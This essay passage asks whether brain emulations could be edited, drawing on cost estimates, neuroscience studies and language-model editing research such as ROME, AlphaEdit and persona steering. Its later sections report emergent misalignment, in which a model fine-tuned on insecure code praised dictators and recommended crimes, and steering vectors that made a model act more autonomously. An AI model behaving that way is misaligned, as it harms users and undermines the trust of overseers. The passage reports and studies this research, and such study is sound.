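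The search also grows very quickly if edits interact. Changing 360 cortical areas one at a time, making each either more or less excitable, takes 720 variants and costs about $138 million at the middle estimate. Trying every pair of these edits in different areas takes about 258,000 variants and costs $50 billion.

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* forecasts that such experiments will be very inexpensive, and that running "tens of thousands or billions" of them would quickly teach engineers how the brain's structure produces its functions. Their cost depends mostly on how long each one lasts. A test of one subjective minute takes 12 seconds and costs about $133, so 10,000 of them would cost $1.3 million, which a well-funded laboratory could afford today. A billion tests of one subjective day each would cost $192 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. At these prices, the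 forecast is plausible for reflexes and perception, but much less so for moods or character.

Cheaper computing would change this a lot. The first three rows of the table are the 2026 estimates, and the last two show prices 100 and 10,000 times lower than the middle estimate.

| Price per hour | One copy, one subjective day | 1,000 copies, one subjective day | 1,000 copies, one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
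| $80,000 | $384,000 | $384 million | $140 billion |
| $40,000 | $192,000 | $192 million | $70 billion |
| $20,000 | $96,000 | $96 million | $35 billion |
| $400 | $1,920 | $1.9 million | $700 million |
| $4 | $19 | $19,200 | $7 million |

If prices halved every two years, the hundredfold drop would take about 13 years. By 2048, around when Schons thinks the first human emulation might exist, an hour would cost about $20 and the day-long search about $94,000. If prices instead levelled off around 2040, as they did in the version of Sandberg's model that Hanson criticised, the same search would cost about $1.5 million. In either case, the first editors would probably pay less than 2026 prices, unless AI brings emulation forward by decades.

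Spending more on chips would let the editor run more variants side by side, but it would not shorten the wait. At five times real time, a subjective year takes 73 days. Each generation has to finish before the next begins, so ten generations tested for a subjective year each would take two years.

A neural network trained to imitate the emulation might be even cheaper. About 15 H100s could run it at the 10¹⁵ operations a second that djbinder cites, and 1,000 subjective days would cost roughly $720,000. But an editor who found a useful change in the network might have no way to make the same change in the emulation.

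### Variables the model leaves out

According to Asimov Press, the special advantage of brain emulations is that they combine the manipulability of a computer model with the realism of a biological one. An editor gets both only for the biology that the model includes. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) note that the 2008 roadmap covered eleven levels of detail, from individual molecules to a single equation for a whole population of neurons. Every added mechanism needs more data and computing, so they expect different companies to sell emulations that leave out different things.

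Diazepam (Valium) relieves anxiety by strengthening the effect of the inhibitory transmitter GABA. An editor could imitate it crudely in the fly model by making every inhibitory synapse 30% stronger. But diazepam acts on several subtypes of GABA receptor, and experiments in mice link one subtype mainly to sedation and another to relief from anxiety. An editor who wants to relieve an emulation's anxiety without sedating it needs a model that distinguishes these subtypes.

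The scan limits which drugs an editor can imitate later. According to djbinder, even expansion microscopy can label only four to six kinds of molecule in one pass and up to 20 with repeated staining, and each extra round adds to the cost. The brain has dozens of known transmitters and neuromodulators, many of which act on several kinds of receptor. Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can measure an unstained receptor afterwards. The modellers could use averages from other people's brains instead, but the virtual drug's effects would then partly reflect those averages rather than the person's own brain.

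A search could also favor edits that work only because of errors in the model. Linssen and Koene point out that if the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons can fire in unison when they otherwise wouldn't. An edit that only broke up this false synchrony might score well but would be useless in a real brain. The editor could check the best-scoring edits by rerunning them with shorter steps, though halving the step roughly doubles the computation.

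### Slow effects and incomplete tests

A virtual antidepressant might need eight weeks to work. Simulating those eight weeks would take 11 days of computing and cost about $10.8 million per copy at the middle estimate. A trial with 25 treated copies and 25 controls would cost about $540 million, far more than giving the drug to 50 patients. So at 2026 prices, a virtual trial makes sense mainly for changes that no one could safely make in a person.

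Longer runs also depend more on the plasticity rules. djbinder thinks an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after years on some drug, still recognisable but with altered emotions and a different way of learning. Comparing edited copies with unedited ones would not reveal the error, because both would have the same wrong rules.

Sotala acknowledges that a modification could have unseen long-term problems, and suggests testing each copy intensively over a long period. Linssen and Koene describe tests that psychologists could use, such as the N-back test of working memory, in which people watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter shown a few places earlier. Other tests measure planning, language, dexterity or social understanding, and personalised tests could check whether someone still has particular memories. But there is no agreed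 set of tests for an emulation, and Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they model connectivity well but have limited behavioural validation.

Selecting among many edited copies makes the gaps in a test more dangerous. Suppose an emulation scores higher the less its virtual heart speeds up when a dog appears. A copy would do well if it had lost its fear, but also if it were half asleep or no longer recognised dogs. One random edit is unlikely to do any of these neatly, but an editor with 1,000 variants picks whichever scores best, and there may be many more ways to dull a mind than to remove one fear from it.

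Direct access partly solves this problem. The editor can compare the winning edited copy with unedited copies, neuron by neuron, while each reads a book or talks to a friend. If half the cortex behaves differently, the edit did more than intended, even if every test score looks normal. But Linssen and Koene note that nobody can yet decode spikes in general, so the editor could see that something had changed without knowing whether it mattered.

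### Plasticity after the edit

The brain may also counteract an edit. When neurons fire less than usual for a day or so, many of them strengthen all their incoming synapses until their activity returns to normal, a process called homeostatic scaling. An emulation with realistic plasticity would do this too. Suppose an editor raised a neuron's threshold by 1 millivolt in the fly model. If scaling then made every input about 14% stronger, the neuron would fire as it did before, and the edit would seem to have worn off. If the editor later restored only the threshold, the neuron would be too excitable.

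In software, the editor could switch off scaling in that area or change its target activity level, which nobody can do so selectively in a living brain. But scaling presumably helps prevent runaway activity, so turning it off could cause something like a seizure.

An edit can also spread through learning. When Minnick and colleagues trained their simulated fly, overactive cells early in the smell pathway led it to weaken nearly all the connections that were supposed to store separate smells. Full access let the team find the cause and turn the overactive cells down to 15% of their strength. They could recognise the fault, two thirds of the Kenyon cells firing constantly, because they already knew from living flies that only 5 to 10% should respond to an odour.

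## Why access is not the same as knowing what to change

Biologists have measured how the fly's Kenyon cells should behave, but nobody has done this for the cells behind a fear of dogs, let alone those behind someone's patience. The argument that emulations would stay hard to edit rests mainly on this missing knowledge and on doubts about how quickly anyone could acquire it.

### Copying without understanding

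Robin Hanson's argument, like the 2008 roadmap, starts from the idea that a team could copy a brain without understanding the whole. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that it is enough to understand how each type of cell processes signals. Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, writes in PsyPost's *Five ways superintelligence revolution might happen* that the approach would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". A team that copied a brain this way might still not know what to change in order to edit the mind.

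Bostrom also expects cruder emulations to come first, with distorted, roughly human minds. Their makers would presumably want to correct the distortions straight away, but they would not know which numbers in the emulation were wrong.

Hanson's second premise is that the brain is tangled. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) compares it to "spaghetti object code". Programmers write source code, which has named parts and often comments explaining them. A compiler turns this into object code, which consists of machine instructions without the names or comments. In spaghetti code, the instructions also jump back and forth, so no stretch of them does one identifiable job. Hanson asks readers to imagine receiving dozens of decades-old financial programs, as object code only, and having to work out a general financial system from them.

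No evolutionary pressure kept the brain's functions separate, so treatments aimed at one function regularly affect others. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease, for example, imitate the transmitter dopamine. They steady movement but cause compulsive gambling in a minority of patients, because the brain uses dopamine for reward as well as for movement.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) concludes that emulated minds "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". He applies this to ageing too. Brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, grow inflexible with experience, so he expects emulated minds to become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries and retire. An editor who understood the brain could presumably restore the flexibility, but Hanson doubts it, because programmers have only limited success restructuring old software, even though people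 wrote it.

His limited set of tweaks is not very small. One of his economic forecasts is for a time when 1,000 useful tweaks are available, more than the 720 single-area changes to excitability that an editor could try one by one. Bostrom's two examples from 2014, extra neurons and altered excitability, would both count as tweaks. So the two men disagree less than their reputations suggest. The open question is about edits larger than a tweak but smaller than a redesign, such as removing one fear without changing anything else.

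### A chip with nothing hidden

An experiment shows how someone with complete access to a working system can still fail to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the processor of an early Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections. From this map, that team wrote a simulator that was in effect an emulation of the chip, accurate enough to run the original games.

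Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and could alter anything. They treated the start-up of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a separate behaviour. Engineers know exactly how this processor works, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's findings against that knowledge.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
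|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several distinct types | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some matter to only one game | They belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness |
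| Average the activity over each region | Rhythms that differ by region, much like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator, which holds results, does not affect the other number stores | It does affect them |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Some components follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

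The removal experiments are the most relevant to editing. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. A careless experimenter might mistake a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong for one dedicated to that game. An editor who wanted to give the player an extra life would find nothing to change in the processor, because the rules of the game are in the cartridge.

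That example also shows why the test may be too harsh. A processor runs whatever program someone plugs in, so its transistors have little to do with any particular game. Neurons seem more specialised, as the fly's feeding neurons and the single skill that light erased in mice suggest. Jonas and Kording also used only methods that graduate students learn, and studied only the first moments of each game. They think removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Someone who already understood binary numbers might have found the adding circuit by looking for it.

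In other respects, a brain would be harder to understand than the chip. It has hundreds of types of neuron, and they behave partly at random, while the chip does the same thing every time. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a response to the study, suggests that researchers could describe a chip one module at a time, then combine the descriptions using the wiring. Nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has modules within modules as a chip does.

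Jonas and Kording did not try to edit the chip, so their study is only indirect evidence about editing. But it is good evidence that an editor would need more than extra data to know what to change.

### Every brain has its own format

Even if an editor learned how one person's brain stores the meaning of "dog", that knowledge might be useless for editing another person's brain. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of *Superintelligence*, reports Bostrom's explanation that brains have no standard format for concepts.

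If you swap any two neurons in a layer of an artificial network and move their connections with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of 1,000 neurons can be ordered in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways, so a list of connection strengths from one network is meaningless in another that does the same job. Real neurons have more fixed positions, especially near the senses, as in the mouse's smell clusters. But no two people have met the same dogs, and there is no reason to expect their brains to represent those dogs with corresponding cells.

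Copies of one emulation start with the same format. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, which should be easiest between copies. Suppose one copy spends a year learning French while another learns the piano. An editor could compare the French speaker with the original snapshot, list every synaptic change, and add those changes to the pianist. Whether this would work depends on whether the two sets of changes interfere with each other. The list would also include changes from everything else the French speaker did that year.

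Putting French into a stranger's brain is a much bigger job. The editor first has to find how that brain represents bread, yesterday and several thousand other concepts, so that the French words can be connected to them. The words also have to be connected to the sounds the person can already tell apart and to the muscles of the mouth. Then the editor has to turn all this into changes at particular synapses, many of which already store something else. The editor could use a French speaker's brain as an example, but couldn't copy its solution into the stranger's brain.

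Hammerton describes AI-directed brain editing from *Deep Utopia*, in which a superintelligence supplies the knowledge of what to change. The book's description, in *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today*, also says that human nature becomes completely malleable at "technological maturity", roughly the point when a civilisation has developed nearly every technology that physics allows. This is consistent with Hanson's view, because he is writing about the first ems and assumes that no such AI exists.

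### Deleting a memory from a toy network

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network simple enough to show what happens when an editor guesses wrong. The example is only an illustration, not a model of human memory.

The network has 1,000 units. Each is either +1 or −1, and each connects to all the others. A memory is a pattern, meaning one particular setting of all 1,000 units. To store 50 random patterns, set the connection between units $i$ and $j$ to

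$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{\mu=1}^{50} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}$$

where $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $\mu$. Every pattern therefore adds its own term to every connection. To recall a pattern, start the network somewhere near it and let each unit take the sign of its total input. Once the network is in pattern 1, the input to unit $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\xi_j^{1} \approx \xi_i^{1} + \text{interference}$$

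The first part, the signal, has size 1 and holds the unit at its correct value. Interference from the other 49 patterns has a typical size of $\sqrt{49/1000}$, or about 0.22. The interference overcomes the signal at only about three units in a million, so the memory is stable.

An editor who knows pattern 1 exactly can subtract its term, $\xi_i^1\xi_j^1/1000$, from every connection. This removes the pattern's signal and leaves only interference, so if the network starts in pattern 1, about half the units flip at the first update. The other 49 memories work slightly better than before because each has one fewer source of interference.

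If the editor has to guess the pattern and gets 10% of the units wrong, the guess agrees with the real pattern at 900 units and disagrees at 100, an overlap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Subtracting the guess's term reduces the signal to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on the correctly guessed units and raises it to 1.8 on the others. Because 0.2 is about the same size as the interference of 0.22, around 165 of the 900 units flip at the first update. Almost none of the other 100 do, so the edit damages the memory without cleanly removing it. Later updates are harder to calculate, since each unit that flips changes the input to all the others.

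| Units guessed wrong | Signal left on the correctly guessed units | Share of those units that flip at the first update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 46% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 4% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.3% |

Random guessing would get half the units wrong, so an editor who gets only 30% wrong knows quite a lot about the memory. Even so, the edit barely changes the memory.

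These patterns are random, so a bad guess does little harm to the other memories. It can do more harm when memories are related. Suppose one pattern stands for the dog's bite and another for the street where it happened, and the two agree at 700 of the 1,000 units. The editor records the bite while the subject is also thinking about the street, and mistakenly writes down the street's value at 100 units. After the subtraction, the bite still has a signal of at least 0.6 on 800 of its units. The street has no net signal on the 100 units the editor got wrong, so about half of them flip as soon as the network tries to recall it. An exact subtraction would have left the street with a full signal on every unit.

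The editor in this example also knows the rule that stored the memories, an advantage no editor of brains has. Without the formula for $w_{ij}$, even someone with a perfect recording of pattern 1 would not know what to subtract.

### Memories, skills and values

Some edits require more knowledge of what to change than others. Nobody has compared these edits experimentally, so the order below is a judgement based on how an editor could find each target and check the result.

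| Edit | What the editor has to know | Time a fair test might take |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken one memory | Which synapses take part when the person recalls it | Hours |
| Remove one skill | Which synapses the skill uses, and which of them other skills share | Days |
| Add a memory | How this brain represents everything in it | Days |
| Add a skill | The same, plus how perception and movement fit together from moment to moment | Weeks |
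| Change a value | How it affects choices, including in situations the person has never met | Months or years |

A memory is the easiest target because the editor can ask the person to recall it. When the person thinks about being bitten, for example, the cells involved become active. Researchers have already found such cells in mice, but only ones they had tagged during the original learning.

An editor can find a skill in a similar way, by having the person perform it, but people can't describe most of what they are doing. The brain also stores skills separately from memories of learning them. Henry Molaison, who lost most of both hippocampi to surgery in 1953, got better over several days at drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had tried it before. Deleting an emulation's memories of its piano lessons would probably leave it able to play.

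Adding a skill to an emulation is harder than removing one, because many kinds of damage will stop a skill but very few arrangements of synapses will produce it. The easiest way to add a skill may be to teach it to the emulation and then copy the emulation.

Values are the hardest to edit. A person doesn't recall honesty at any one moment, and the trait shows up only as a tendency across thousands of decisions. Horgan quotes Hanson as saying that ems inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", including desires that no longer serve a purpose. Suppose an editor wants to make an emulation more loyal to a friend. The emulation might become fonder of the friend, more gullible, or frightened of being alone, and for weeks all three would look like loyalty. They would produce different behavior only when the friend asked for something wrong, so a test would have to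 include such a request.

The strength of an appetite is an exception. Drugs that block testosterone reliably reduce sexual desire, and a doctor can prescribe them without knowing how the brain represents the people a patient desires. An editor could do the same in an emulation that includes hormones. Such adjustments fit easily within Hanson's limited set of tweaks.

### Emulations as instruments for neuroscience

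One reply is that all this describes what people know before they have an emulation, and that an emulation would be the best tool yet for learning the rest. Rafal Smigrodzki made a version of this argument to Hanson in the 2016 exchange. He argued that editors would have access to the state of every cell, and that brain science would have advanced enormously by the time anyone could build an em. He also thought that the brain organises itself from a few principles, and that it must be modular because a few hundred electrodes and some software can already bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord to move a limb.

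Hanson answered that the electrodes are a single piece of evidence and don't show that the brain is more modular than ordinary software. He wrote that nobody knows whether a few principles would be enough without a lot more detail. He called the idea that ems would be vastly easier to modify "wishful thinking".

Smigrodzki is probably right that the brain's principles take up less space than its contents. The human genome's roughly three billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte, while one byte per synapse takes 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much. But knowing the principles helps mainly with building a generic mind. A fear of dogs is stored in the 100 terabytes of synaptic data, and someone who knew every rule of learning would still have to find it there.

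The toy network offers better support for the reply. An editor whose guess is 10% wrong can start the network from that guess and let it run before subtracting anything. Each unit gets a signal of 0.8 towards the true pattern against interference of 0.22, so the network will almost certainly correct all 100 mistakes within a couple of updates. The editor can then read off the exact pattern, which was the missing knowledge, and subtract it. A brain's memories are not fixed patterns of this kind, but an editor can still make any working emulation recall something and record what happens.

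An emulation of a person can also talk, unlike the Atari chip. Experimenters could record every neuron while it described its street, its mother or the dog, and build a dictionary from neural activity to meaning for that one mind. At five times real time and $40,000 an hour, 1,000 subjective hours of these interviews would cost $8 million, a small fraction of the price of a search over copies. The dictionary would work for every new copy of the same snapshot. It would be much less help in explaining why one pattern of activity leads to another, which an editor needs to know to predict side effects.

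In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) expected better tools to shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. With an emulation, obtaining data would no longer be a bottleneck at all. Biologists who study how genes regulate one another may be slightly closer to that point than neuroscientists, since they can now both measure and alter genes on a large scale. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of that work, says that doing both should help, but that modelling entire networks explicitly may still not be feasible.

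How long it would take to learn what to change depends a good deal on how simple the brain is. Jonas and Kording write that if it is simple, people can guess a model, test it and eventually arrive at the right one, but that if it isn't, this process may never converge. The time also depends on how much people's brains have in common. If the format of memories differs between people but the rules for storing them are the same, editors would only need to work out the format for each new emulation. If the rules differ too, they would have to study each emulation from scratch.

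The other large uncertainty is who does the interpreting. Hanson assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability, so the neuroscientists will be people or ems of people. That assumption looks much weaker than it did in 2016, because most forecasters now expect human-level AI before the first human emulation. AIs doing the research might then work out most of what to change in order to edit memories and skills within a few years of the first scan, or even before it. Testing would still slow their work on values. An emulation running at five times real time would need two years to show whether an edited loyalty lasts through ten years of ordinary life, unless a theory of the brain were good enough to make the test unnecessary.

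## What artificial neural networks show about editing

Nobody has an emulation to test editing on, but engineers can already read, change, copy and restore every number in an artificial neural network. Researchers have used that access for several years to edit language models, the networks behind chatbots. Their results are the closest available test of whether full access makes a large, opaque network easy to edit.

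A language model predicts how a text continues. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which carries information from one word to another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Training sets the layers' weights, which are numbers roughly comparable to synapse strengths. The values that flow through the layers for a particular text, called activations, correspond loosely to the firing of neurons.

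### Changing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, the method that much later work builds on or argues with. They began by looking for the place where a model recalls a fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the same sentence through the model three times:

1. They ran it normally and saved all the activations.
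2. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. They added the noise again but put back one saved activation. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation had carried the fact.

They ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward part.

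ROME treats the weights $W$ in that part as a lookup table, in which a key $k$ (the activations for "Space Needle") retrieves a value $v$ (what the model associates with it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor records $k$. An algorithm then searches for a $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". In its simplest form, the last step is

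$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The new weights turn $k$ into exactly $v$. They also affect any other fact whose key $q$ overlaps with $k$, in proportion to $k^{\top}q / k^{\top}k$. If that ratio is 0.2, the other fact gets a fifth of the change, much as related memories interfered with each other in Hopfield's network. ROME reduces the problem by steering the update away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

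Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts, one at a time. After almost every edit, GPT-2 XL rated the false answer as more likely than the true one, and it did so for 96% of reworded questions. On questions about similar subjects, it still preferred the true answer 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. But the edits worked in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location did not change the model's answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, because the model stores the two statements separately.

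### Finding a fact and finding where to edit it

ROME's success seemed to show that finding a fact in a model tells an editor where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They traced each fact, edited it at various layers, and compared the tracing results with the editing results.

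In the layer that ROME edits by default, edits worked slightly worse where tracing had found more of the fact (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer tested, including layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. Tracing was hardly more useful when the goal was to erase a fact.

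Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information stored at others. If so, an editor might cure an emulation's fear of dogs without finding the memory behind it. But the memory might remain, and a different cue might bring the fear back. They studied only simple facts in two fairly small models, so their result doesn't show that finding where information is stored is useless for editing in general. They think understanding a model will probably help people edit it at least sometimes.

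### Letting the model answer freely

Editing studies typically report success rates near 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced much of that success to how the edits were tested. The usual test feeds the correct words back to the model as it answers, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. It also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct answer. Without the cut-off, one edited model correctly named the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize but then kept repeating his name.

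Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from existing quizzes and edited models to correct their wrong answers. The models answered freely, and another language model marked the answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. The team then made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model.

| Method | Success after a single edit | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated knowledge preserved after 1,000 edits |
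|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, a form of ordinary training | 61% | 53% | 7% |
| ROME | 59% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT, which spreads ROME's change over several layers | 55% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND, a second network that predicts the change | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE, an added memory module | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| GRACE, an added memory module | 1% | 2% | 100% |

Ordinary training kept the most edits but ruined nearly everything else in the model, while GRACE preserved the rest of the model but could barely make an edit. An editor with a snapshot would notice the damage and restore the earlier model, but would still not have 1,000 working edits.

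### Protecting what the model already knows

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage mathematically. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and look for directions that those keys hardly use. A projection $P$ then confines each change $\Delta$ to these directions:

$$\Delta P K_0 = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

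The edit therefore leaves the model's output roughly the same for all the sampled facts. After edits inserting 2,000 false facts, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. It also did as well as before on six general language tests, even after 3,000 edits. But its score on questions about similar subjects fell from 89% to 68%. The guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and nobody can list every fact a model has stored.

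Two independent researchers, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), repeated the work in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48 to 49% of the time, which is no better than chance because the test compares two answers. GPT-J had recovered to 98% by 10,000 edits, and the researchers could not explain why. Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it became worse at telling which requests to refuse.

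Even at 2,000 edits, the models' longer answers were often incoherent, though a bug in the published code may be partly responsible. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, the likely cause is an extra step that rescales each layer's output, which breaks the assumption behind AlphaEdit's mathematics. A human brain differs from Llama far more than Gemma does, so a formula made for Llama can't be expected to work on a brain.

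### Side effects outside the test

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of side effects from editing a model. Changing someone's birthplace may alter other facts about that person, which a tester would think to check, but it may also alter seemingly unrelated facts because the model happens to represent them in similar ways. The paper measures that similarity by running each fact through the model once, so an editor could get a warning before making the change.

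Most tests of an edit check only facts that someone chose in advance. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that such tests cannot show which other facts the edit has unexpectedly corrupted. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) raises a similar problem with removing dangerous skills. Engineers try the edited model on some new prompts and release it if the skill seems gone, but other inputs can bring the skill back. The paper proposes proving that a skill is absent for every input within a region of the model's internal representations. This gives a stronger guarantee than any test, but only for that region.

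Better maps of a model's workings may help with editing. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traces the circuit a model uses to reason with a fact and guides the edit by that circuit, instead of always changing the same layers. But *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that findings about a model's internal workings are often ambiguous. It reports that MEMIT, an editing method inspired by such findings, can create a shortcut tied to the subject's name. A model edited this way might connect the Space Needle with Paris in answers that have nothing to do with location.

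### Steering a trait

An editor can also change a model's character without touching its weights. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described persona vectors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains. The only input is a description of a trait, such as flattery. Software collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtracts one average from the other:

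$$p = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha p$$

Adding $\alpha p$ to the activations $h$ strengthens the trait when $\alpha$ is positive and suppresses it when $\alpha$ is negative. Setting $\alpha$ to zero stops the change at once. The equivalent in an emulation would be a constant extra input to chosen neurons, like deep brain stimulation with billions of contacts instead of a few.

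The effects can be large. *PERSONA* (2026) raised a model's carelessness score by 81 points and its score for being outgoing by about 40. It had almost no effect on dependability, probably because the model already scored close to the maximum.

Changing only the intended trait is harder. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits in a model with 35 billion weights. All five mainly made the model act more independently. The vectors for persistence and judging risk shifted their own traits by 0.52 and 0.40 standard deviations, but shifted autonomy by 1.29. An experimenter who measured only persistence would have judged the persistence vector a modest success and missed its larger effect on autonomy.

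Vectors may also stop working when the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 of them and found that their effects dropped significantly when the model had to write emails or summaries. Combining several vectors weakened the traits and made the text less coherent. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work on personality in which vectors were good at detecting a trait but weaker at producing it. An editor could find a pattern that reliably indicates how patient an emulation is and still be unable to make it more patient by adding that pattern.

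### Editing by gradients

The most widely used way to change a network requires no map of it at all. The editor writes down the wanted behaviour as a number to minimise, usually called the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{keep}}$$

The first term measures how far the model is from the new behaviour, and the second how far it has moved from behaviour the editor wants to keep. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the second counts. An algorithm then calculates the gradient, which lists how much $L$ would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces $L$:

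$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The process repeats with new examples until the behaviour is good enough.

Calculating a gradient is much more efficient than testing one synapse at a time. A single calculation gives the effect of a small change in each synapse, and it typically takes only a few times as long as running the model once.

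Companies use this method to turn networks that only continue text into assistants that follow instructions, without knowing what most of the weights do. This is a large change, and I think it is the best evidence against Hanson's view that people cannot usefully reorganise a mind they don't understand.

 The networks did, however, acquire their original abilities through the same kind of training, and a brain did not.

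### Narrow training, broad change

With gradients, the editor no longer has to know which weights to change, but does have to specify the behaviour completely, or training can change other behaviour too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would write insecure code without being asked.

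Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The 2026 paper traces it to a small set of directions in the model's activations that existed before the training. Blocking those directions during training reduced the broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a copy without that training produced misbehaviour at rates of up to 45.4%. Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the tendency. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention components were the same in every misaligned model it examined.

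The size of the effect is less certain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies a lot between questions, though a model's activations before the training partly predict where it will appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little more training quickly restores good behaviour, but most of that recovery vanished when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

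Someone editing an emulation could make the same mistake. Suppose the editor trains it to stay calm in 6,000 scenes with dogs, some of them growling. It might learn that dogs are harmless, or it might stop caring about getting hurt. Both changes would reduce the loss equally, unless $L_{\text{keep}}$ included scenes with traffic, fire and cliffs.

### What gradients would need from an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer brain simulators support automatic differentiation, which calculates gradients through the simulation. Modellers use it mainly to fit unknown parameters to recordings. An editor could use the same software to fit an emulation to a desired behaviour, but would face several difficulties.

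Spikes are the first obstacle to calculating a useful gradient. Strengthening a synapse slightly usually changes nothing until it causes an extra spike, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Programmers get around this by treating the spike threshold as gradual, but only when calculating the gradient. This works in artificial spiking networks, though the direction it gives is only approximate.

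Memory is another constraint. The algorithm works backwards through the scene, so it needs a full log of the emulation's state, which takes up 35 exabytes a second. Saving every hundredth state and recalculating the rest as needed would cut the memory needed for one second to about 0.7 exabytes, which is still equal to 200 snapshots. Storing only the variables that change quickly would reduce it further.

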